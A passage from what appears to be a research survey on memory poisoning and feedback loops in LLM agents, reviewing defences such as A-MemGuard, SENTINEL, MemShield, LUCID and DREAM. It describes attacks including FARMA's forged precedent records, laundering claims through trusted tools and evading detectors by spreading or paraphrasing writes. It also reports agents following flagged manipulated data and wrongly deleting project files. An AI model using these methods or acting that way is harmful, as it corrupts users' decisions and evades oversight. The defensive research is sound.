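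The researchers tested how much agents relied on what they were told by replacing every patient reply with "Unknown" in MediQ, a benchmark in which an agent questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. This lowered the agent's score from 41.25 to 30.5 before training, but only from 61 to 55.5 after training, so the replies mattered less to the trained agent's score. A measure of how consistently the agent kept to its initial judgment rose with training from 78.7 to 92.8. Some of this persistence may have been justified, since the trained agent also scored much higher than the untrained one when every reply was "Unknown".

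Zou and colleagues' remedy, AREW, marks individual steps as helpful or unhelpful. For example, a question is helpful if it brings out new information, and a change of belief is helpful if it raises the agent's confidence in the correct answer. Training then shifts credit from unhelpful steps to helpful ones within the same attempt. AREW outscored ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons. In one test of learning a user's preferences, the score rose from 18.3 to 80.3.

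The size of that gain is uncertain. The score was 40 when the researchers reversed 10% of the marks at random and 65 when they reversed 20%, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs. AREW also can't mark changes of belief without the correct answer, which developers may have during training but a deployed agent doesn't.

### Four notes from one origin

An agent can also take every piece of evidence into account and still give some of it too much weight. Let $H$ be the claim that supplier B is unreliable, and let $e_1$ to $e_4$ be the four notes against B. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading all of them are

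$$\frac{P(H \mid e_1,\dots,e_4)}{P(\neg H \mid e_1,\dots,e_4)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \prod_{i=1}^{4} \frac{P(e_i \mid H, e_1,\dots,e_{i-1})}{P(e_i \mid \neg H, e_1,\dots,e_{i-1})}$$

As before, the planted note raises the suspicion from 10% to 25%. But after reading that note, the agent will avoid B and write another note whether or not B is unreliable. If it does so 95% of the time in both cases, the second note multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, or 1. The third and fourth notes don't change the odds either, so the suspicion should stay at 25%. If the agent treats the four notes as independent, the suspicion rises to 90%.

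This mistake also blunts any real evidence that arrives later. Suppose that each on-time delivery from B should divide the odds by three.

| On-time deliveries from B | Suspicion, notes counted as independent | Suspicion, notes counted as one report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 25% |
| 1 | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 4% |
| 3 | 25% | 1% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.4% |

An agent that counts the notes correctly needs one delivery to bring its suspicion back to the original 10%, while one that counts them separately needs four. At 90% suspicion, the second agent is unlikely to order any.

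### Storing several explanations

Liao and colleagues' remedy, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions with a score for each. After the timeouts, it might store both "API X has failed" and "API X is temporarily limiting requests", so that the agent has a reason to try again. If new evidence of strength $\delta$ supports a conclusion with score $p$, the score becomes

$$p' = \min\big(1 - (1-p)(1-\delta),\ 0.99\big)$$

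On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent with BeliefMem succeeded 59.9% of the time. When the memory kept only the most likely conclusion about each fact, success fell to 28.7%. When it kept the alternatives but hid their scores, success was 51.8%, so most of the benefit came from keeping the alternatives visible. But the researchers built the memory from expert examples before the test began, so the agent's own actions could not reinforce a mistake. The test therefore can't show whether BeliefMem would break a feedback loop.

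Liao and colleagues also tested whether BeliefMem could correct false beliefs. They selected 102 strongly flawed memories that ranked highly in searches while the correct conclusion didn't appear at all. They updated each one ten times, choosing at random between valid and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many memories as a system that stored single conclusions, and needed 4.75 updates on average. This is evidence that BeliefMem uses corrections better once they arrive, but the researchers supplied the observations, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would seek them out by retrying API X.

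The scoring formula treats every observation as independent, so it overcounts evidence that comes from the agent itself. Four notes from one origin, each with a strength of 0.7, raise the score from 0.7 to 0.91, 0.97 and finally the maximum of 0.99. An LLM estimates the strengths, and Liao and colleagues warn that the scores are not calibrated probabilities.

When an observation supports a rival conclusion, a separate rule lowers the old conclusion's score to 0.25, while a newly added rival starts at 0.7 or higher. One contrary observation can therefore reverse the ranking. This helps a true correction take effect quickly, but it also means a single false web page could demote a well-supported true belief. The old belief would remain visible as an alternative.

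### Limiting the weight of each source

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, examines a memory system called Nous, which gives each observation a reliability $r$ between 0 and 1. For each fact, Nous stores a probability for every possible value and updates these by Bayes' rule. If there are $n$ possible values, an observation in favour of one value multiplies its odds against any other by

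$$\frac{r\,(n-1)}{1-r}$$

With two values and $r = 0.75$, the odds triple, as in the supplier example.

Singh first found that this updating gave no clear gain on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. He compared Nous with the simple rule of accepting the latest statement, using 385 questions. An LLM judge scored Nous at 69.6 and the simple rule at 72.5. On a stricter measure based on matching words, Nous scored 36.8 and the simple rule 36.3. Singh explains that the benchmark rarely contains conflicting statements of differing reliability, and that Nous had been giving every statement the same reliability anyway.

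BeliefMem, by contrast, lost almost half its LoCoMo score when it kept only one conclusion per fact. The difference may arise partly because the simplified version of Nous still listed earlier values, so it kept the alternatives.

Updating helped once Nous could distinguish reliable statements from unreliable ones. Singh had an LLM estimate each statement's reliability from its wording. Phrases such as "I think" lowered the estimate, and "confirmed" raised it. He then tested 60 invented scenarios in which statements about a fact conflicted or went out of date. The table gives the share of correct answers.

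| Situation | Nous with reliability | Latest statement | Most frequent statement | LLM reading every statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact with false statements | 100% | 42% | 100% | 75% |
| Conflict between reliable and unreliable statements | 100% | 25% | 0% | 83% |
| Clear change | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Recent change | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Confident falsehoods and hesitant truths | 0% | 42% | 50% | 17% |

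In the first four situations, Singh made the true statements sound more confident than the false ones, which favours Nous. In the last situation, the false statements sound more confident, and Nous got every answer wrong.

An attacker can easily create that last situation by writing confidently. The LLM gave false claims in an authoritative style an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore caps each statement's reliability according to the channel through which it arrived:

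$$r = \min(\text{provenance},\ \text{content})$$

Confident wording then can no longer raise a web page above the limit for web pages. To test this, Singh simulated a true belief supported by four trusted observations and added false observations from a channel with a limit of 0.2. The table shows how often the false value won.

| Memory rule | 1 false observation | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
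| Believe the latest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Believe the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust the wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cap by provenance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cap limits each observation separately, not a source's total influence. It withstands mass repetition because, when a fact has two possible values, an observation with a reliability of 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged, and a less reliable one lowers the odds of its own claim. Above 0.5, every repetition adds some support, and Singh found that the defence failed when the channel's limit was above about 0.55. The formula also implies that the safe limit falls when a fact has more possible values. With four values, an observation with a reliability of 0.4 doubles the odds of its claim, so enough repetitions would outweigh the correcting evidence.

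The purchasing agent would therefore still overcount its own notes if Nous trusted them at 0.75. The cap would help only if the notes kept the low limit of the web page they came from. When Singh laundered false claims by passing them through a trusted tool, the attack again succeeded every time. The attack failed when the claims kept their original limit, but Singh leaves to future work the tracking a real system would need to preserve that limit.

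The cap also weakens true corrections. When Singh sent accurate corrections through a channel with a limit of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%, and in the scenarios with the most false statements it fell to 21%. If a false belief already has trusted support, the cap can prevent a true correction from overturning it. For example, an online review that praised B's punctuality would do little to outweigh four trusted notes.

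## Detecting a loop

An agent in a feedback loop may never receive the evidence that would correct it, or may give that evidence too little weight, so somebody else has to notice the problem. Most security checks examine one input, one memory or one session at a time, but a loop can look normal at each of these levels.

### What a single session can't show

Chu gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious document during a routine web search. The document corrupts the agent's memory and changes its behaviour weeks later, with nothing abnormal to detect at either point. The agent reads a page and saves a note in the first session, then retrieves the note and acts on it in the later one. These are everyday operations, and neither session contains both the source of the note and the harm. Lin and colleagues make the same argument about detectors that examine a single turn of a conversation.

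A feedback loop adds intermediate sessions in which the attacker does nothing. In its third note, the purchasing agent accurately records a real order that arrived on time. A reviewer who saw only that session would have no reason to object.

Checking memories one by one has a similar weakness. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which LLM detectors missed 66% of poisoned memory entries. The paper gives the example of a rule to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which seems sensible until a phishing email arrives.

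Chu therefore calls for audits of memory across sessions. Such an audit needs a log of what the agent read, retrieved from memory, wrote and did in each session. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the RetailAgent team) proposes recording much of this, including the source and search rank of every retrieved document and whether an agent's output later becomes its input. It is a position paper and doesn't test the proposal. An audit would also need a rule for telling harmful loops from ordinary reuse, because every agent with a memory reuses its own output.

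### Comparing memories with one another

A-MemGuard looks for memories that lead to unusual conclusions. When a user makes a request, the agent retrieves several related memories, four in most of the tests. The defence then takes these steps:

1. For each memory separately, the model writes out how that memory bears on the request.
2. The model reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and the relations between them, called a reasoning path.
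3. The defence scores how far each path differs from the others, and drops any memory whose path exceeds a threshold.
4. It saves the rejected path in a separate store of "lessons".
5. Before the agent acts, the defence compares its plan with these lessons. If the plan resembles a past failure, the agent must revise it.

Writing $\hat\rho_i$ for the path from memory $m_i$, $\hat P$ for the set of all the paths and $S$ for the scoring function, the agent keeps only the memories with

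$$S(\hat\rho_i, \hat P) \le \tau$$

Wei and colleagues first tested A-MemGuard against AgentPoison, an attack that writes malicious records directly into memory. They used two tasks, two models and two search methods, DPR and REALM. The table shows the attack's success rate before and after adding the defence, both at retrieval and in the agent's final result.

| Task | Model and search method | At retrieval | In the final result |
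|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2% | 100% → 36% |
| Medical records | GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2% | 100% → 13% |
| Medical records | Llama 3.1 8B, DPR | 100% → 2% | 100% → 36% |
| Medical records | Llama 3.1 8B, REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6% |
| Question answering | GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 20% → 2% | 36% → 23% |
| Question answering | GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 25% → 6% | 28% → 18% |
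| Question answering | Llama 3.1 8B, DPR | 38% → 0% | 48% → 43% |
| Question answering | Llama 3.1 8B, REALM | 32% → 18% | 54% → 34% |

The paper's headline claim that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95% holds for retrieval in the medical task. The final attack success rate fell by 64% to 94% in that task and by only 11% to 36% in question answering. A-MemGuard's effect on normal accuracy ranged from a gain of 14 percentage points to a loss of 12.

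A second test used a MINJA-style attack, in which the attacker only asks questions and the agent stores its own wrong answers. A-MemGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama. Without a defence, the share of successful injections rose each round, which Wei and colleagues interpret as a self-reinforcing cycle. But the attacker kept sending questions during those rounds, so the rise may reflect both the agent's own feedback and the attacker's continued questions.

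The lessons are the part of A-MemGuard meant to break such a cycle, and their effect depended on how many the agent consulted. On medical records, removing the lessons raised the attack's final success rate only from 36% to 41%, while removing both the lessons and the comparison raised it to 71%. But when the agent consulted six lessons instead of the usual four, the rate fell from 36% to 13%. With eight, it was 17%, and accuracy on normal tasks was 47%, down from 64% with four. These tests used records written by an attacker, so they don't show how the lessons would affect a growing loop.

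### When the poison is in the majority

If only a small part of the memory is malicious, as A-MemGuard assumes, retrieving more memories makes its comparison more reliable. When Wei and colleagues increased the number retrieved from two to eight, the attack's final success rate on medical records fell from 42% to 4%.

A feedback loop gradually undermines the assumption. By the fourth month, all four of the purchasing agent's notes lead to the same conclusion about B, so none of them stands out. If an accurate report that B delivered on time then arrived, its reasoning would be the outlier. A-MemGuard could discard the report and save its reasoning as a mistake to avoid, which would strengthen the loop. Wei and colleagues didn't test this case, but it follows from A-MemGuard's design.

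The comparison also doesn't help at the very beginning of a loop, when there may be only one relevant memory. Pan and colleagues' adaptation of A-MemGuard for their MemForm benchmark had to skip the comparison whenever it received a single record.

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., July 2026) presents an attack that deliberately creates a poisoned majority, the Forged Amplifying Rationale Memory Attack (FARMA). It targets an agent's records of its own past reasoning. The attacker needs some way to write to the memory, such as a compromised plugin. They first add three forged records of a completed safety check, then ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The attacker labels all of them as the agent's own verified work.

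The same paper proposes a defence called SENTINEL. The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of task, model and defence. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely with an empty memory and unsafely after the attack. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Task | Model | No defence | Keyword filter | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importing medical records | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
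| Question answering | GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 48% | 38% | 0% |

The medical agent had to choose between importing data with validation and importing it without, and nothing in its input contradicted the forged records. In the other tasks, the agent could also see search passages or product listings. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that this competing evidence made the attack less effective.

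The comparison may be harder on A-MemGuard than it looks. If the memory was also empty before the attack, all 13 records were forged, and no method based on agreement could have identified them. The researchers also describe A-MemGuard as comparing new entries with clusters of older ones, whereas the original method compares the reasoning that each retrieved memory produces.

FARMA shows how a detector that relies on agreement can fail once false records outnumber true ones. The attacker writes all the false records in FARMA, so it isn't a feedback loop, but a loop can produce the same kind of majority without further help from the attacker.

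### Looking for signs of forgery

SENTINEL screens records before the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them. Four simple filters check for suspicious words and untrusted sources. A fifth layer, the Reasoning Guard, looks for five signs of forged reasoning:

- The record presents itself as the agent's reasoning but came from outside.
- It cites more precedents than the memory contains.
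- It is dense with stock phrases such as "established pattern".
- It claims a perfect success rate over many runs.
- Its opening matches the format of forged decision logs.

Each sign gets a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the guard rejects the record if

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{5} 0.2\,s_i > 0.5$$

Rejection therefore requires at least three signs. A false count of precedents, for example, adds at most 0.2, so it can't cause rejection by itself.

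In the medical task, the FARMA attack succeeded every time without the Reasoning Guard and never succeeded when the guard was used alone, so the guard accounted for all of the protection. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 harmless records, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%.

These results measure how well SENTINEL recognises the attack it was built around. The researchers compiled its list of suspicious phrases by analysing FARMA's templates. The Reasoning Guard gave no significant protection in a preliminary test against an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased the records.

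A real feedback loop would probably evade SENTINEL even without paraphrasing, because the agent's notes are genuine. The purchasing agent wrote them itself, and if the fifth note mentions four earlier ones, the memory does contain those four.

### Checkers that share the agent's mistakes

If the notes are genuine, a detector has to judge whether they are right. Asadolahi and colleagues studied which checkers can do this for an agent that overrates its own wrong answers. As before, $b_i = r_i - U_i$ is the amount by which the agent's grade for memory $i$ exceeds its true value. A checker gives the memory a new score $V_i$, with an error of $\nu_i = V_i - U_i$. What the paper calls the Error-Independence Assumption sets two conditions:

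$$\mathrm{Corr}(V, U) > \tau_{\text{tru}}, \qquad |\mathrm{Corr}(\nu, b)| < \tau_{\text{dec}}$$

The left-hand condition requires the checker's scores to track the truth, and the right-hand one requires its errors not to follow the original grader's bias. The constants $\tau_{\text{tru}}$ and $\tau_{\text{dec}}$ are cut-offs. The right-hand condition is needed because a checker that is right more often than the agent could still approve the falsehoods the agent believes, and so be of little use for finding them.

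The researchers tested checkers on 300 memories in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered factual questions and graded its own answers. It had marked 144 answers as correct, but only 15 of those were. The researchers also lowered the memories' grades according to each checker's verdicts and measured how well the new grades correlated with whether the answers were correct. Before any correction, the correlation was 0.22.

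| Checker | Correlation with truth | Correlation of its errors with the original bias | Grades' correlation with truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering again to test consistency | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Same model, told to look for faults | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
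| Average of the three GPT-5.4 judges | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Checker using retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

GPT-5.4, the frontier model in this comparison, tracked the truth better than the smaller judges but still poorly. It also tended to err where Haiku did. Only the checker that looked up outside evidence met both conditions.

The error correlations in the table may partly reflect poor judgment rather than shared blind spots, because both errors are calculated by subtracting the same true value. If half of all answers are right, and the agent and the checker each grade by tossing a fair coin, their errors will have a correlation of 0.5 even though they share no misconceptions. The last column doesn't have this problem, and it also strongly favours the checker with retrieved evidence.

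Asadolahi and colleagues also calculate how much a checker can help. They split its error into a part that follows the inflation and an unrelated part, $\nu = \beta b + \eta$, and move each grade some fraction of the way towards the checker's score. For $\beta$ below 1, the best choice of fraction reduces the variance of the inflation by

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)^2}{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta)}$$

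If both variances are 1, a checker can remove half of the variance when $\beta = 0$ and a fifth when $\beta = 0.5$. Under this formula, a checker is useless only when $\beta$ is at least 1, although the paper describes error independence as a necessary condition for correction. A checker with a smaller shared bias can still help, which fits the modest improvement from GPT-5.4.

### Why more judges added little

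Averaging several judges cancels only the mistakes they don't share. In the experiment, the two strongest judges' errors had a correlation of 0.69. Even the best combination of all three judges, found using the true answers, had a correlation of only 0.42 with the truth, and its errors still had a correlation of 0.30 with the original bias. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

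Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem in a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of statements relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. In the main test, $\bar\phi$ was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6. By the same formula, two judges with a correlation of 0.69 are equivalent to 1.2 independent votes.

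The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Kohli's judges weren't checking an agent's memory, so these figures don't apply directly to that task. For instance, unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time in Kohli's main test, far more often than in Asadolahi and colleagues' experiment. But in both studies, the judges' shared errors were the main obstacle, and adding more models of the same kind did little to remove them.

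### Evidence under an attacker's control

The checker with retrieved evidence did better because its verdicts depended on documents as well as on a model's beliefs. Asadolahi and colleagues describe the ideal case as

$$W \perp Z \mid U$$

where $W$ is the evidence the checker reads and $Z$ is the agent's internal reasoning. Once the truth $U$ is fixed, the evidence has no remaining connection with the agent's mistakes.

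This condition was plausible in their experiment, where the agent made its own mistakes and nobody had tampered with the documents. It fails if the attacker controls both the source of the false belief and the evidence used to check it. Suppose the checker investigates supplier B and finds the same web page that misled the purchasing agent, or another by the same attacker. Even if it reads the page correctly, the checker then accepts the same false claim as the agent, so $r = V = 1$ while $U = 0$, and their errors are identical.

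The agent's own copies of the claim, for example in a company database, can mislead the checker in the same way.

Testing the checker beforehand might not reveal this weakness. Developers can measure the two correlations only on a sample with known answers, and a low error correlation on untampered documents doesn't predict the correlation after an attack. For the purchasing agent, delivery records from B's other customers would be better evidence than a second web search, as long as neither the attacker nor the agent could change them.

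### Many records, few origins

A monitor could also look for patterns in how a belief develops, without judging whether it is true. One warning sign is a large number of supporting records that come from very few sources.

Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, tested a detector of this general type. It ignores what the retrieved memories say and examines three features of how they were written:

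- the share of pairs written close together in time
- the overlap between writers, which is 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of memories
- the largest share of memories from the same session or other context

In their example, an agent retrieves four memories, and one attacker wrote three of them within seconds in a single session. The features are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, which is enough to raise an alarm.

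The researchers ran the detector on 48 combinations of model, search method and dataset. It caught 99% of poisoned batches of memories, compared with 38% for an LLM judge that read each memory separately. The full system, which sends unclear batches to such a judge, also caught 99% but raised false alarms on 9.6% of clean batches. If one batch in 1,000 were poisoned, about 99% of its alarms would be false.

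Attackers can also adapt. The full system caught 73% of poisoned batches when the attacker used different writers, 87% when the attacker spread the records over time, and 47% when the attacker disguised all three features. The system does not cover attacks that use a single poisoned memory.

MemShield would probably miss the purchasing agent's loop, because the notes are a month apart, come from different sessions, and have the same writer as the agent's unpoisoned notes. To detect the loop, a monitor would have to trace each note to its outside source, and would find that four notes came from one web page. Lineage records like those in MemLineage could supply this count, but no published experiment seems to have tested it as a loop detector.

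Counting origins can miss a loop, because laundering can inflate the count, and so can an attacker who publishes the claim on several sites. It would also raise false alarms, since a user's single statement that they are vegetarian can properly lead to hundreds of records.

Zhang and colleagues propose watching for a related pattern, in which one document dominates search results across unrelated sessions. This check might expose poison written to match every request, like the varied copies in *Zombie Agents*, but it would miss a loop confined to one topic, such as the choice between two packaging suppliers.

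### A different decision with clean memory

Another way to look for a loop is to repeat a task with a clean memory and see whether the agent decides differently. Karamchandani and colleagues used this comparison to determine whether each FARMA attack had worked, but they didn't test it as a way to detect attacks on deployed agents.

Their experiment used an empty memory as the clean one. An agent in use has a memory full of legitimate preferences and experience that are supposed to change its decisions, so replaying its tasks with an empty memory would raise constant false alarms. A copy saved before the attack would be a better baseline, but the operator would have to know when the attack took place. The operator could also remove all the records that descend from one outside source and repeat the task, which requires reliable provenance.

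Two runs can also differ by chance. If an agent refuses B's offer 80% of the time, two runs with the same memory will disagree 32% of the time. The monitor would therefore have to run each version several times, in an isolated environment so that the replays don't place real orders.

A difference between the two runs shows that something in the removed memory affects the decision. Unlike the blocked-path test, replay doesn't show whether the agent's own records made the effect stronger. It also misses dormant poison unless the repeated task contains the trigger, and feedback that runs outside the memory. For example, if the ordering system has already marked B as inactive, the agent will see that status in both runs and may avoid B each time.

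An alarm must also have consequences beyond informing the agent, because in the investment tests, agents that flagged manipulated data still followed it.

### Rising confidence without new evidence

In the supplier example, the agent's suspicion of B keeps rising although its only source on B is still one web page. After each session, a monitor could record the agent's confidence in the claim and the number of outside sources on it, and raise an alarm when confidence rises without a new source.

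This is only a proposal, but there is some evidence that confidence can rise in this way. Lin and colleagues describe experiments by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent took a related test in a new one. The agent's stored note sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had. Editing such notes made the agent rely on the claim less. The experiments show that a single write can inflate confidence, but Mao and colleagues didn't test whether it keeps rising over many cycles.

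Confidence is hard to measure because agents often don't state it, and when they do, the numbers may not be reliable probabilities. Confidence can also rise for a good reason without new evidence, for example when the agent finds a mistake in its earlier reasoning. The monitor could miss a loop that has already settled, since confidence stops rising once it reaches its maximum. An attacker could also avoid the alarm by publishing a new page about B every month, which the monitor would count as new outside evidence.

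## Repairing memory and breaking the loop

Deleting a false claim from an agent's memory is not enough to break a feedback loop, because the agent has already written decisions, summaries and rules that rest on the claim, and these remain.

### What the first deletion leaves behind

At the start of the fourth month, the purchasing agent has the planted note about B and three notes of its own. If it counts every note as a separate report, its suspicion of B is 90%. Deleting the planted note lowers this only to 75%, although the agent now has no evidence against B. B would need three on-time deliveries to bring the suspicion back to the original 10%.

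Deleting all four notes would immediately restore the 10% but would also destroy true information, because each of the agent's own notes combines a fact (A delivered on time) with a false reason for the choice (B is unreliable). By this time the error may also have reached other records, each of which needs a different repair.

| What remains | Repair |
|---|---|
| The planted note | Delete it, and stop the agent from reading the web page again |
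| The agent's notes on its orders from A | Keep the deliveries and remove the reason |
| A general rule to buy packaging from A | Delete it after correcting the notes |
| A copy of the claim in the company's supplier list | Restore the earlier entry |
| B's inactive status in the ordering system | Reactivate B |

The order of these repairs matters because if the operator deletes the rule before correcting the notes, the agent may infer it again from them. This is the error reproduction that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe. Even the corrected notes record several good deliveries from A and none from B, so the agent might still write a rule favouring A.

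In the MemoryDojo experiments, deleting only the original entries would have left poisoned descendants in 18% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved any poison.

To find such descendants, an operator needs a record of what the agent derived each note from. Provenance systems such as MemLineage can supply one, but they may also flag some harmless notes. Restoring a copy of the memory from before the attack avoids the tracing, but it discards everything legitimate the agent has learned since and leaves the supplier list and B's inactive status unchanged.

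The four repair methods described next judge each record individually and reduce the influence of those that look harmful. When they find a bad record, none of them removes the records derived from it.

### LUCID

Asadolahi and colleagues designed LUCID for their SQL agent, which sees its own grade beside each past query it retrieves. LUCID looks for three warning signs:

- The query causes an error, runs for more than 30 seconds, or gives different results on two identical runs.
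- The query runs but returns nothing, or only blank values, when the question calls for an answer.
- The query searches for a name or similar value that doesn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from an unrelated record.

If LUCID finds one of these signs, it changes the record's grade from correct to wrong. It does this without access to the right answer, and it doesn't rewrite the record. The agent can still retrieve the record, but the record is now marked as a failure. The checks need no extra calls to a language model.

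The researchers compared three versions of the agent on all 1,534 BIRD questions, in two random orders. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Agent | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Ordinary memory improved accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and memory with LUCID improved it by 4.5. The average difference is about 44 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.2 to 3.6 points in the first order and 2.1 to 5.6 in the second, so LUCID probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain after only two runs.

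This test had no attacker, and a planted falsehood may not cause any of the warning signs. The purchasing agent's orders go through without errors, produce deliveries and name a real supplier. The third sign might catch an attack that makes an agent pay an account the user never mentioned, but it would also flag an account number that the agent had remembered correctly.

### When demotion helps

LUCID misses many wrong records and demotes some good ones. Let $\rho$ be its precision, the share of flagged records that really are wrong. Let $g$ be the average gain from demoting a wrong record and $h$ the average loss from demoting a good one. The expected effect of acting on a flag is then

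$$\rho g - (1 - \rho)h$$

This is positive when $\rho g > (1-\rho)h$. Adding $\rho h$ to both sides gives $\rho(g + h) > h$, so demotion helps if

$$\rho > \frac{h}{g + h}$$

Suppose that demoting a wrong record prevents one future error and demoting a good one causes three. Demoting flagged records then reduces errors only if more than 3/(1 + 3), or 75%, of them are wrong. If 90 of 100 flagged records are wrong, demoting them all prevents 90 errors and causes 30. If only 60 are wrong, it prevents 60 errors and causes 120.

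In the BIRD experiments, 90% of LUCID's 649 flags were on wrong records, while about 46% of all records were wrong. Asadolahi and colleagues compare this precision with a 50% threshold, which assumes that $g$ and $h$ are equal. They didn't measure $g$ or $h$, but at 90% precision, demotion helps as long as $h$ is less than nine times $g$. The 90% also seems to include records that the agent had already graded as wrong, where demotion changes nothing, so precision could be lower among the grades that LUCID changed.

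In a feedback loop, $h$ can be very large for some records. If the purchasing agent has only one record of an on-time delivery from B, demoting that record removes the only evidence against the false belief.

The same researchers also found that which records are demoted matters more than how many. Claude Haiku 4.5 had marked 144 answers as correct, but only 15 were. The checker that looked up outside evidence rejected 123 of the 144 and none of the 15 correct ones. Demoting 123 at random would have demoted about 13 of the correct answers and made the grades a worse guide to the truth than before. Lowering every grade by a fixed formula doesn't help either, because right and wrong answers that started with the same grade would still share a grade.

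### Letting suspicious memories fade

LUCID can check a stored query by running it, but many memories contain nothing to run. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) developed DREAM, which instead examines the list of numbers that represents each memory in searches. DREAM multiplies each memory's similarity score in retrieval by a weight between 0 and 1, so a memory whose weight approaches zero practically stops appearing without being deleted.

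Between tasks, DREAM adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent each memory and measures how stable the memory is. The researchers expect poisoned entries to be less stable than ordinary ones. DREAM treats a memory as suspicious if its stability score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average. Because this threshold is relative, if the scores were normally distributed, about a fifth of the memories would fall below it even in a clean store.

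A memory recovers weight if it is stable and has proved useful. Otherwise its weight $w_i$ shrinks:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad \lambda_i = \lambda_0 (1 + k s_i)(1 - c_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the suspicion accumulated over repeated tests, and $c_i$ measures how much the memory has contributed to successful tasks. Both range from 0 to 1. For the medical agent EHRAgent, Liu and colleagues set $\lambda_0 = 0.4$ and $k = 10$. After one step, a memory with $s_i = 1$ and $c_i = 0$ then keeps about 1% of its weight, while one with $s_i = 1$ and $c_i = 0.9$ keeps 64%.

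They tested DREAM against AgentPoison, a poisoning attack that writes directly to memory, and MINJA, one that works through ordinary questions. In the tests, EHRAgent answered questions about two hospital databases, eICU and MIMIC-III. The table shows results for GPT-5.4-mini without and with DREAM.

| Attack | Task | Attack success | Accuracy on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Medical records, eICU | 100% → 2% | 71% → 85% |
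| AgentPoison | Medical records, MIMIC-III | 100% → 0% | 55% → 62% |
| AgentPoison | General questions | 60% → 0% | 26% → 61% |
| MINJA | Medical records, eICU | 91% → 2% | 70% → 77% |
| MINJA | Medical records, MIMIC-III | 63% → 0% | 44% → 49% |
| MINJA | General questions | 91% → 12% | 29% → 58% |

Liu and colleagues write that DREAM consistently had the lowest attack success rate against MINJA, but on general questions an LLM auditor did better, stopping the attack completely. DREAM's results also depend on tuning. The researchers used different settings for each agent, and their main results come from the best settings they tried. On general questions, raising $k$ from 15 to 25 lowered accuracy from 61% to 32%. DREAM might therefore help less on a new task until someone tunes it for that task.

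DREAM answered ten queries in 178 seconds using 46,484 tokens, which is 53% less time and 38% fewer tokens than A-MemGuard, the defence that compares memories with one another.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the stability test could design poison to pass it, though they consider this difficult with the access most attacks assume. A feedback loop might get past DREAM even if the attacker hasn't designed the poison to do so. The purchasing agent retrieves its notes for every order, and every order succeeds, so the notes build up a high $c_i$ and resist fading. An accurate report on B that the agent never acts on would not get this protection.

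### Repairing lessons before reuse

DREAM evaluates a memory without considering the current task, but a lesson that is harmless in one task can be dangerous in another. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns that routine cleanup means clearing the whole workspace. When a later user asks it to remove only temporary files, it follows that lesson and deletes project files as well.

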